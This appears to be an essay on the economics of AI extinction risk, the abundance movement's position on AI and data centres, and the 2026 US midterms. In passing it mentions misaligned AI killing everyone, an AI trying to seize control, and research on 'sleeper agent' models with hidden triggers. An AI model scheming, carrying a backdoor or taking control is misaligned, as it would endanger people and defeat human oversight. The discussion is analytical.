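Crawford accepts that people sometimes trade speed for safety, but he doesn't say how much of one they should give up for the other. Between 2023 and 2026 several economists tried to estimate how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Their answers range from a one in three chance to almost none, mostly because they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

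### One model, two answers

The simplest calculation comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He imagines that society can use an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes people richer but carries some chance of killing everybody, so society must decide when to stop. All the danger comes from using the AI, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, faster growth could reduce the total danger.

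After T years of use, consumption per person is c = c₀ × e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today and g is the yearly growth that AI brings. The chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c)

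where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply costs and benefits equally, so they drop out.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to well-being. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

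Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today.

Jones supposes that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should then keep using AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

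If γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With today's consumption set at 1, v equals 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so people stop once they are 57% richer. This takes 4.5 years and carries about a 4% chance of extinction. Most economists would find this version more believable, because few people who are already rich would risk their lives at those odds to become far richer.

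Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", but the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6, or 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on. Because v starts at 6 in every version, the same is true of any yearly risk above 1.67%, whatever γ is. At lower risks, people who disagree about γ will disagree about how long to keep the AI running.

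An average also hides big differences between people. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. By this reasoning, the poor have the most to gain from taking the risk, and AI executives should be among the most cautious people. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that these leaders' careers show the opposite temperament, and that they may end up making the choice for everyone.

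### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society faces the whole danger once, on the day it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. When γ is 2, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so it stays below 7 however rich people become.

This ceiling explains most of the results. The model discounts the future by 1% a year and the death rate adds another 1%, so a future of infinite wealth is worth 7/0.02, or 350. The future without AI is already worth 325, so nobody should accept more than a 7% chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. For 10% growth, the limit is 4.9%.

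Longer lives raise the ceiling. If AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the future is worth about 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | First model: years of AI use | First model: total risk accepted | Second model: one-time risk accepted for 10% growth | Second model: the same, with death rates halved |
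|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

This is the best economic argument for taking risks with AI, and it depends on medical advances. Surprisingly, if AI lengthens lives, caring more about future generations can raise the extinction risk that is acceptable in the model. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

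The model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same odds of dying in both cases, but extinction would leave no one to carry on. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of these figures.

The model also assumes that society must take the gamble now or never. Suppose AI would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. If society goes ahead today, a person can expect to live 180 years on average. If society waits ten years, about one person in ten dies in the meantime. Waiting still gives people more expected years of life if it cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to below about 6%. So even people who care only about living longer may want a delay, provided somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

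Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, written for effective altruists, extends Jones's model to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had stopped at a locally good answer and missed a better one. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Jones invented his risk figures to illustrate the trade-off between growth and risk, while the economist Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, based his on forecasts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether faster science is worth the danger that it will help terrorists to engineer viruses. Clancy expects AI to make such viruses easier to build, but the study is not about AI taking control.

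Clancy imagines that all scientific research stops for a year and then resumes. For a long time nobody notices, since it takes about 20 years for science to become technology and another 54 for the technology to reach a typical person. After that, incomes are permanently about 0.25% lower than they would have been, and people die slightly younger. But if science is going to make the world more dangerous, the danger arrives a year later.

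The forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people debated questions about catastrophe. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were specialists. Clancy worked out what their answers implied about each year of the dangerous period, which might begin in the late 2030s.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance per year that a person dies in an engineered pandemic | 0.002% | 0.04% |
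| Roughly equivalent to | an extra COVID-19 every 48 years | an extra COVID-19 every 2.5 years |
| Chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Faster science is a mistake if humanity's long-run future is worth more than | about 19,000 years of present world welfare | about 95 years of present world welfare |

Deaths short of extinction do not change the conclusion. Science is worthwhile as long as the extra chance of dying is below about 0.13% a year, and both groups expect much less. In Clancy's preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Using the specialists' forecasts reduces that benefit by nearly a third.

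The result is different for extinction, as the last row of the table shows. Clancy applies that row to Cowen's guess that humanity will last for some centuries but not for 50,000 years. Cowen should take the risk of extinction seriously if the specialists are right. If the superforecasters are right, it need not be a main concern unless he expects people to become much richer and humanity to last for more than 10,000 years.

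Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. The participants who best predicted what others would say tended to see less danger. People who feared AI also gave higher odds to a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, which suggests that their fear came more from a gloomy temperament than from special knowledge. In an earlier project, specialists expected about 2.75 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, but only one seems to have happened.

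These are decent reasons to lower the specialists' estimates, but the two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about 140, and an error of less than threefold about small attacks can't justify a gap that large. The tournament also ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither group had seen much of the technology that might let amateurs design viruses.

Clancy then allows for two more possibilities. The dangerous discoveries may already have been made, in which case slowing science achieves nothing, or faster science may produce defences sooner and shorten the dangerous period. If each has an even chance, that leaves about a 6% probability that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

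How reassuring a 6% chance of being wrong is depends on what is at stake. On Clancy's figures, those 6% of cases would outweigh the ordinary benefits of science if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. The cases in which science shortens the period of danger could offset this, but nobody knows by how much. Clancy avoids this sort of calculation because he distrusts models stretched so far beyond experience. He recommends speeding up science in general and reducing particular dangers separately, with more effort going into the first. Most progress writers would be comfortable with that, and it makes sense for science as a whole. It is less useful for AI, where the same few companies are producing both the benefits and the danger.

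### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where p(doom) is the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions. The economy then grows by perhaps 30% a year, as fast as computing power has grown, unless the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once.

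With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts the second future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with γ at 1 and about 0.001% with γ at 2, so this model is even more sensitive to γ than Jones's.

The same planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the same result in another form, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years makes up only 0.28% of the total value of the future. Anyone who thinks that people in the year 2300 matter as much as people today should reject both numbers.

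Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with γ at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They compare this with the roughly $50 million spent worldwide on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and conclude that the world spends far too little.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, replied to the first version of the paper with *The economics of AI apocalypse* (Pethokoukis, 2025). He reads the paper as a case for ending the development of advanced AI, and objects that its conclusions rest on unprovable assumptions about risk and future value. He argues that slightly different assumptions would lead to different advice.

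He is right, and the revised version gives a good example. Its results imply that the baseline values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. No evidence about how people behave supports a number near 430. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%. One could defend a higher figure by arguing that extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths, but then the case for caution depends on that moral claim, and the economics adds little.

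Pethokoukis also complains that the paper neglects existing dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might help to prevent. This objection is stronger than it looks. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year without AI, and a well-behaved AI would remove it completely, the acceptable risk from AI rises from 0.28% to about 3.5%, even with the paper's high value of life. The revised paper accepts that reducing other dangers would strengthen the case for AI, but answers that AI might just as well make them worse, for example by designing deadly germs.

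His remaining objection, which Andreessen also makes, is that machines have no goals of their own. He recommends going ahead carefully, adjusting along the way, and perhaps starting a large federal programme of safety research. This is a moderate position, but he does not estimate how much risk he would accept.

### What to spend on safety

In 2025 Jones asked a more practical question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* According to Pethokoukis, he found that governments should spend at least 1% of national output on this every year, and probably much more. The best level of spending was about 16% in his main calculation and averaged 8% across many sets of assumptions. For comparison, Jones estimated that countries gave up about 4% of output to fight COVID-19, which killed a small fraction of those it infected. He also asked whether governments should tax AI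 chips to pay for research on reducing the risk.

The numbers are so high because lives are worth so much compared with income. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average American consumption. But nobody can usefully spend as much as safety is worth. One per cent of American output is more than $270 billion a year, thousands of times the world's 2020 budget for safety work, and it would take years to train enough people to spend it well. Even so, spending much more than today is justified under almost any assumptions, unlike stopping or racing ahead.

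This spending falls short for ordinary economic reasons. A country that makes AI safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including people not yet born. Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister, made this argument about extinction risks in general in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Progress writers already use the same reasoning to defend public funding of basic science, so they should find it easy to accept.

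### Which growth figure?

All of these models assume that AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast. Jones chose 10% a year to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and Growiec and Prettner assumed 30%. Most forecasts for the next decade are far below both numbers.

Cowen refuses to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, but in 2026 he expected AI to raise growth from about 2% a year to 2.5%. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours technology, also predicts modest effects over the next ten years. It reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6% since. Even a return to the earlier rate would be an achievement.

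Jones has himself given a reason to expect slow gains, in a 2026 paper about "weak links". Most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest task limits the whole. Suppose that AI instantly does a third of the work in every job, and people still do the rest at their usual speed. Each job then takes two thirds as long, so output rises by half at most. If this change takes 30 years, it adds about 1.4% a year, even though the AI is infinitely fast at what it does. (Jones later went to work for the AI company Anthropic, though a paper that predicts slow gains from AI is hardly a sales pitch.)

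The weak links disappear if AI can do *every* task, including physical ones. Growiec and Prettner assume it can, and that there will be enough energy and hardware to keep expanding. The gap between 2.5% and 30% is therefore mostly a disagreement about whether AI will do nearly all of the work or all of it.

The evidence so far fits the lower forecasts better. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase". The idea behind this is the J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or even dips for years while companies reorganise themselves around a new technology, and the gains appear later. But even double the recent average of 1.6% would be only 3.2% a year, much closer to the modest forecasts than to Jones's 10%.

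The choice of growth figure matters so much because, in Jones's first model, using AI is worthwhile only if δ × 6 is no more than g. The highest acceptable risk is therefore the extra growth divided by six. Jones does not apply this rule to modest forecasts, but it implies that an extra half a percentage point of growth justifies a risk of at most 0.5/6, or about 0.08% a year.

| Effect of AI on growth | Extra growth per year | Highest acceptable chance of extinction per year |
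|---|---|---|
| Cowen's 2026 forecast | 0.5 points | 0.08% |
| Return to the productivity growth of 1947 to 2007 | 0.7 points | 0.12% |
| AI does a third of all work, phased in over 30 years | 1.4 points | 0.23% |
| Jones's illustration | 10 points | 1.7% |
| Growiec and Prettner's baseline | about 28 points | 4.7% |

Whether 0.08% is a demanding limit depends on how dangerous AI is. Pethokoukis quotes an average forecast from users of the website Metaculus, made in February 2025, of about an 8% chance that AI would wipe out all or nearly all of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, this is about 0.11% a year. That risk would be well within the limit if AI brought 10% growth, but too high under Cowen's forecast. It is inconsistent to predict modest growth from AI and then justify the risk by assuming enormous benefits.

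Cowen could reply that an AI too weak to transform the economy is also too weak to destroy it. Jones similarly argues that the AI most likely to bring huge gains is also most likely to be dangerous. If so, a modest forecast for AI implies both smaller gains and less danger, and the case for going ahead might still hold.

But growth and danger may not rise together. Hospitals, building sites and government offices change slowly, and they can hold back the economy for decades after AI has become extremely capable. They would do much less to keep an AI system from breaking into computers or helping someone design a virus. But an AI that tried to seize control of the world would also face weak links, since it would need factories, power stations and a good deal of human help. The weak-links argument is therefore more reassuring about a takeover than about misuse.

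AI's largest benefit would come from preventing deaths rather than from faster growth. In Jones's first model, a fall in the ordinary death rate offsets the risk of extinction one for one. If AI reduced deaths from 1% of the population a year to 0.9%, the acceptable risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points, more than Cowen's entire increase in growth can justify. Anyone who shares his forecast and still wants to accept a substantial risk has to show that AI will save lives on that scale, and that waiting for a safer version would lose more lives than it saved.

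## Abundance politics and the data centre dispute (2025 to 2026)

AI systems run in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. By 2026 residents in much of the United States were trying to block new ones, often with the same hearings and lawsuits that abundance writers blame for the housing shortage. The abundance movement had to decide whether to support building data centres as well as housing, and its best-known book offered little guidance.

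### What the book says about AI

Klein and Thompson open *Abundance*, published in March 2025, with an imagined morning in 2050. Clean electricity costs almost nothing, the tap water comes from the sea, and drones deliver medicines made in orbit. AI has raised productivity so much that most people finish what used to be a week's work in a few days, without losing pay. Klein and Thompson's reason is that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, and so its profits are shared", but they don't explain who distributes the profits or how.

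The scene requires only modest productivity gains from AI. To fit five days' work into three by 2050, output per hour would have to grow by about 2% a year, a little faster than the recent American average of 1.6%. The harder requirements are that people take the whole gain as free time and that the companies that own the AI forgo it.

AI comes up only briefly in the rest of the introduction. Klein and Thompson hope for software that adapts to children who learn differently. They also warn that new technologies could speed up "inequality and despair" without fair policies and institutions. They don't mention misuse there, or systems that escape human control. Their main example of risk is nuclear power. By some counts it is safer than wind, yet the United States started and finished only three reactors between 1973 and 2024, and they blame the federal government for weighing the risk badly.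 Nuclear power is a fair example of too much precaution, but engineers have decades of accident records for reactors and nothing comparable for advanced AI.

Thompson acknowledged the gap a year later in The Ezra Klein Show's *What We Got Right — and Wrong — in ‘Abundance’* (2026). He said the book had no fully worked-out AI policy, but he stood by two ideas from its opening scene. The first was that governments should tax AI companies' profits and give the money to the public. The second was that if AI reduces the amount of work, everybody should work somewhat less, rather than a fifth of workers losing their jobs. The other guest, Mark Dunkelman, who wrote *Why Nothing Works* on similar themes, doubted that Americans would take the time off, because they have usually responded to new technology by working more. Klein pointed out that the labour movement did win the weekend.

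Both of Thompson's ideas concern who gets the gains from AI. They would do nothing to make a dangerous system safer.

In *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, Leyden (2025) argued that the book said too little about technology. Leyden thought government reform alone would not bring abundance, but AI and other new technologies could soon make expensive things cheap for everyone.

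### Klein on preparing for advanced AI

Klein said more about AI in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded shortly before the book appeared. Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and suggested laying off staff as an early step. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was then firing federal workers, and some people defended the cuts as preparation for AGI.

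Klein wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. He also argued that somebody must first decide what the government wants AI to do. He expected AI to produce more of some useful things than the next part of the system could handle. He thought it would be designing much better drug candidates within five to ten years, and there would then be a shortage of laboratory animals, human volunteers and officials who can review the results. If AI invented better solar panels, permits to install them would matter more. Cowen imagined a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI. Klein could imagine that too, but thought somebody would still have to give people the vaccines.

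Klein's argument is close to Jones's about weak links, and it is the most useful idea abundance politics offers on AI. If Klein is right, many of AI's benefits depend on reforms the movement already wants, such as faster clinical trials.

The conversation has much less on danger. Klein said that alignment is a constant problem even with ordinary systems, because an agency that uses one has to tell it what to aim for, though people mostly discuss it as the fear that a superintelligence will turn everyone into paperclips. He also expected AI to make fraud easier, and regretted that Musk was getting rid of officials who recovered money for scam victims. Neither man discussed how likely a catastrophe was, though Klein has elsewhere proposed ways to regulate AI.

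In April 2026 Klein told Thompson and Dunkelman on The Ezra Klein Show that a progressive politics of technology seemed further away than it had at the start of 2025. He thought much of the anger at AI companies was justified, because AI was concentrating power in a few hands and many people felt that an elite was forcing it on them.

### How AI entered the movement's programme

The book lists housing, transport, energy and health as the building blocks of the future, and the movement's organisations added AI. The fullest account is The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile opinion piece from early 2026. It reports that Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, named AI as one of five core policy areas and left out public transport, which it promised to add in 2026. The group also listed AI under energy policy, because the technology will need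 so much electricity. The Abundance 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, and more on energy than on either. The speakers included Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy and Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Some groups in the movement have staff who work on the subject. The Abundance Institute's head of AI policy and its energy lead advised the government on that plan in March 2025 (Chilson and Smith, *Comment on Request for Information*). According to The New Republic, the institute also encouraged the White House to override state AI laws by executive order.

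Others wanted to stay out of it. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled that when somebody asked for the abundance position on AI, he replied, "We want nothing to do with that."

Nobody in the abundance movement is in a position to settle the data centre dispute. The Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what abundance for what* counts 15 organisations on the host committee of the most recent conference, and mentions a bipartisan Build America Caucus in Congress. These groups share the hope of solving problems mainly by unlocking supply, as the think tank put it earlier in *Varieties of Abundance* (2025). Each group can decide for itself whether computing power is in short supply.

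The New Republic also objects to the movement's money, much of which it traces to technology fortunes.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | What it supports, according to The New Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook | A $120 million abundance fund, and the conferences |
| Patrick Collison | Stripe | Half of that fund, and an annual retreat |
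| Arnold Ventures | John Arnold, an energy trader who now sits on Meta's board | An academic network and a section of the news site Vox |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Early support for abundance work |
| Emergent Ventures | Initially a grant from Peter Thiel, co-founder of Palantir | Grants to people and projects |
| Chamber of Progress, a trade association | Technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia | Sponsorship of the 2025 conference |

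These funders don't all want the same thing from AI. Open Philanthropy has also been one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so its support is poor evidence of a plan to keep AI unregulated. A trade association funded by AI companies has a much clearer interest in keeping it unregulated. Funding may explain why AI got so many conference sessions, but it isn't evidence for or against the movement's arguments.

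### What data centres prove

The article is strongest on construction. Abundance writers say that America struggles to build because it has too many veto points. The New Republic answers that data centres are going up quickly, which shows that very large companies can build. Residents have blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres, mainly through public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance writers often want to weaken. The article argues that these procedures are necessary and sometimes still too weak, because companies persuade local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements and then build against the neighbours' wishes.

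The article also argues that data centres are bidding up the price of land, which makes housing scarcer, and that supporting them ties the movement to an unpopular industry. Other critics reject the movement's whole diagnosis. In an August 2025 report, the Open Markets Institute and the Revolving Door Project argued that deregulation cannot cure scarcity, and proposed tighter control of corporate power and large public investment in housing and infrastructure.

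The New Republic's main local example is Memphis, where Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus. According to the magazine, xAI began operating without going through the permit process, possibly illegally, and released toxic gas over a community that already had badly polluted air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some members of the city council knew nothing about xAI's operations.

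This is a good argument against secrecy and for air-quality permits, but weaker evidence for hearings and lawsuits in general. If the account is right, xAI ignored a rule, and more hearings would not have helped much. Residents needed an agency that could measure the exhaust and immediately shut off the generators. Progress writers would handle sonic booms in much the same way, and the approach should also suit abundance writers because they want a government that can act quickly.

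Data centres also don't show that the United States can build whatever it needs. A technology company can look for a willing county anywhere in the country, pay lawyers for as long as necessary and install its own gas generators if connecting to the grid takes too long. Someone building cheap flats in San Francisco can't do any of this. If slow procedures mostly stop builders who have little money or need a particular site, they are blocking the wrong projects, which supports Klein and Thompson's argument. The New Republic concedes that different rules apply to flats, power lines and data centres.

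Abundance writers have a much harder time answering the point about residents' tools. A law that makes it harder to sue over a solar farm may also make it harder to sue over gas generators. Klein and Thompson write that the abundance they want is "not an omnidirectional moreness", so they could consistently welcome solar panels and flats without welcoming data centres. But officials would need a rule for telling good projects from the rest. Even with such a rule, a new power line for a city would also serve the data centre on its outskirts.

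Klein was aware of this difficulty before the data centre fights became national news. When Cowen asked which objection to the agenda troubled him most, he answered that it "does not know what to do about the question of voice" (Conversations with Tyler). People need some way to tell the government that a project will harm them. But the people who turn up to object are unrepresentative, and lobbyists understand public comment periods better than the public does. China built 23,000 miles of high-speed railway while California failed to build 500, partly because China doesn't let objectors sue for years. Klein thinks that such a government can easily become abusive.

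He also distinguished procedures that people want from those that pile up by accident. San Francisco once planned a public toilet that would cost $1.7 million because so many agencies and rules were involved, a result nobody had asked for. Residents who campaign against a data centre, however, know what they are asking for, so removing accidental procedures does nothing to resolve the dispute.

Dunkelman answered on The Ezra Klein Show that people should have "a voice but not a veto". He described a power line that must run from a solar farm to a city through a rich neighbourhood, a poor neighbourhood or an untouched forest. Talking will not produce a route that everyone likes, so somebody has to choose one, and the losers must accept the decision. He admitted that neither he nor the movement had explained who should choose or what would make the choice fair.

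Companies have also started suing, so delay by litigation is now a problem for towns too. By August 2026, some lawsuits were claiming that local moratoria on data centres were unconstitutional, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026).

### Clean power, the grid and the electricity bill

Data centres are also awkward for Klein and Thompson, who wrote the book largely out of concern about climate change. The New Republic reports that natural gas supplies more than three quarters of the on-site power now coming into service at data centres. Nelder (2026), in *NN#3*, complains that officials used to argue at length over how each electricity company should move to renewable energy, but now approve data centres outside that planning process on vague claims of an emergency.

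Abundance writers reply that the country should build clean power fast enough to meet the demand. Klein wants a politics that promises much more clean energy, whereas older environmentalists mostly asked people to use less. A large new customer can also push a government to act. Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, told a Stanford forum on abundance that a data centre developer's "crazy" request for power led to a plan to double the state's electricity generation within ten years (SIEPR). But the added power might not be clean. If gas plants are quicker to approve and connect than solar farms, rushing will favour gas. The reply works only if governments approve power lines and clean power stations much faster than they do now, which raises again Dunkelman's unanswered question about who decides.

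Most residents seem to care more about their bills. Thompson says almost all the energy experts he talks to blame rising prices mainly on scarce and expensive transformers and other grid equipment, not on AI. They attribute the scarcity and expense largely to tariffs. That may be true nationally but wrong for a particular town. A data centre's effect on its neighbours' bills depends on how much new equipment it requires and who pays for it.

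Suppose an electricity company spends $500 million a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the stations and lines. A data centre then asks for another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the company needs new equipment that costs $200 million a year. An ordinary household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

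| What happens | Household's cost per kilowatt-hour | Change in its yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost of the new equipment | 5.8 cents | $83 more |
| The data centre pays for its own equipment | 5 cents | None |
| The grid has spare capacity, so new equipment costs only $40 million a year and everyone shares it | 4.5 cents | $50 less |
| The company builds the equipment, but the data centre closes | 7 cents | $200 more |

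A data centre can lower its neighbours' bills or leave them paying for a power station that nobody needs. Politicians have concentrated on making the companies pay. Abigail Spanberger won the race for governor of Virginia in 2025 partly by promising that data centres would "pay their fair share" for electricity, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York campaigned on taxing them more (GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*). Making the companies pay is probably the best available compromise, and abundance writers have no reason to oppose it. The policy would have to cover the case in the last row of the table, for example through contracts that oblige a data centre's owner to keep paying for the equipment after leaving.

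### Public opinion

At first the public was divided. In one poll that The New Republic cites, 37% of Americans supported data centres and 28% opposed them. Republicans were in favour by 45% to 26%, while Democrats were narrowly against. But Morning Consult found that support for a ban on building data centres went from trailing opposition by two points in October 2025 to leading by five in November. That same month, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies in Georgia, their first statewide victories of this kind in decades, after a campaign about power prices. In Virginia, a Democrat who campaigned against data centres unseated a Republican in a district that includes part of Loudoun County, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world.

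AI itself also became unpopular. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The coming AI backlash*, 26% of voters felt positive about it and 46% felt negative.

The Chamber of Progress, the trade association that sponsored the 2025 abundance conference, told Democrats that they were losing voters by attacking technology companies. Its evidence included a November 2025 poll in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net rating of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2 (Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*). These ratings are little evidence of how voters view data centre construction, since people can like a company's search engine and still not want its data centre near their homes.

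Politicians who had courted the industry noticed the change. In late 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, joined Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and celebrated Texas as the centre of AI development. By August 2026 he was saying that data centre companies had "dug their own grave" and deserved the backlash (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026, *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*).

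Some writers still defended the companies. In March 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published *The joys of data centers*, which set out to debunk the backlash. Lorica (2026) took a more measured view in *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot*, accepting that much of the opposition was justified and that not every project should go ahead, but arguing that the country would need more computing power if AI kept spreading through medicine, science and industry.

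### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio was the centre of the movement against data centres, according to *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026).

The results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally, because campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Even so, they weaken one abundance argument. Thompson and others distrust public hearings because so few people attend, but a ballot measure is open to every local voter, and in nearly all these places the majority agreed with the objectors.

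Local votes on data centres share one fault with housing hearings: outsiders have no say. People who would move into new flats can't vote in the city that blocks the building, and most people who would use the computing power live somewhere else. But a town that would get the noise and higher bills, while users all over the world got the benefits, had good reason to refuse. Companies might win more of these votes if they offered towns a larger share of the gains.

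Few voters seem to have been thinking about human extinction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

The result could still slow AI down. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that Goldman Sachs warned the morning after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Hashim also expected newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to restrict construction. People who worry about AI risk may welcome the delay, but a local moratorium is a clumsy way to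 get it because it doesn't require anybody to test a model or do safety research. Companies can also respond by building in another state or abroad, and Musk said that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing".

Observers disagree about how much AI influenced the rest of the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*). Hashim thinks that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He is probably right, since people can call an issue important and vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

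By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter AI regulation spent $44.4 million on campaigns, while groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gage sums up its beliefs as "AI means abundance", which probably didn't help abundance writers who wanted to keep their distance from the industry. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, in South Carolina.

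Hashim concluded that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money. He expected them to pass a strong AI law in early 2027 and thought they might even discuss a national moratorium on data centres. President Trump would still have to sign any law, but Hashim thought the scale of the defeat had made that more likely.

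## Which precautions these writers accept (2023 to 2026)

Progress and abundance writers have argued since 2023 about which AI precautions to accept. Most accept mild ones, the mildest being research grants, which restrict nobody. Most also reject the strictest, a requirement that companies get a licence before training or releasing a model. They disagree about many of the precautions in between, and some have changed their minds.

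### Research and defences

Paying for alignment research is the easiest precaution to accept, because it doesn't delay any product. Cowen has funded some of it, and Pethokoukis has suggested a large federal programme. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, Crawford discussed subsidies and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

The Institute for Progress turned the idea into specific projects in its 2025 collection of proposals, the Launch Sequence. One would use AI to rewrite insecure old software in safer programming languages. Another would look for new viruses by sequencing the genetic material in sewage and other samples. A third concerned "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a hidden trigger. These proposals partly answer Crawford's demand for detail about differential technological development.

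The weakness of research is that nobody has to use the results. A company six weeks behind a rival can read about a safer training method and keep using its existing one.

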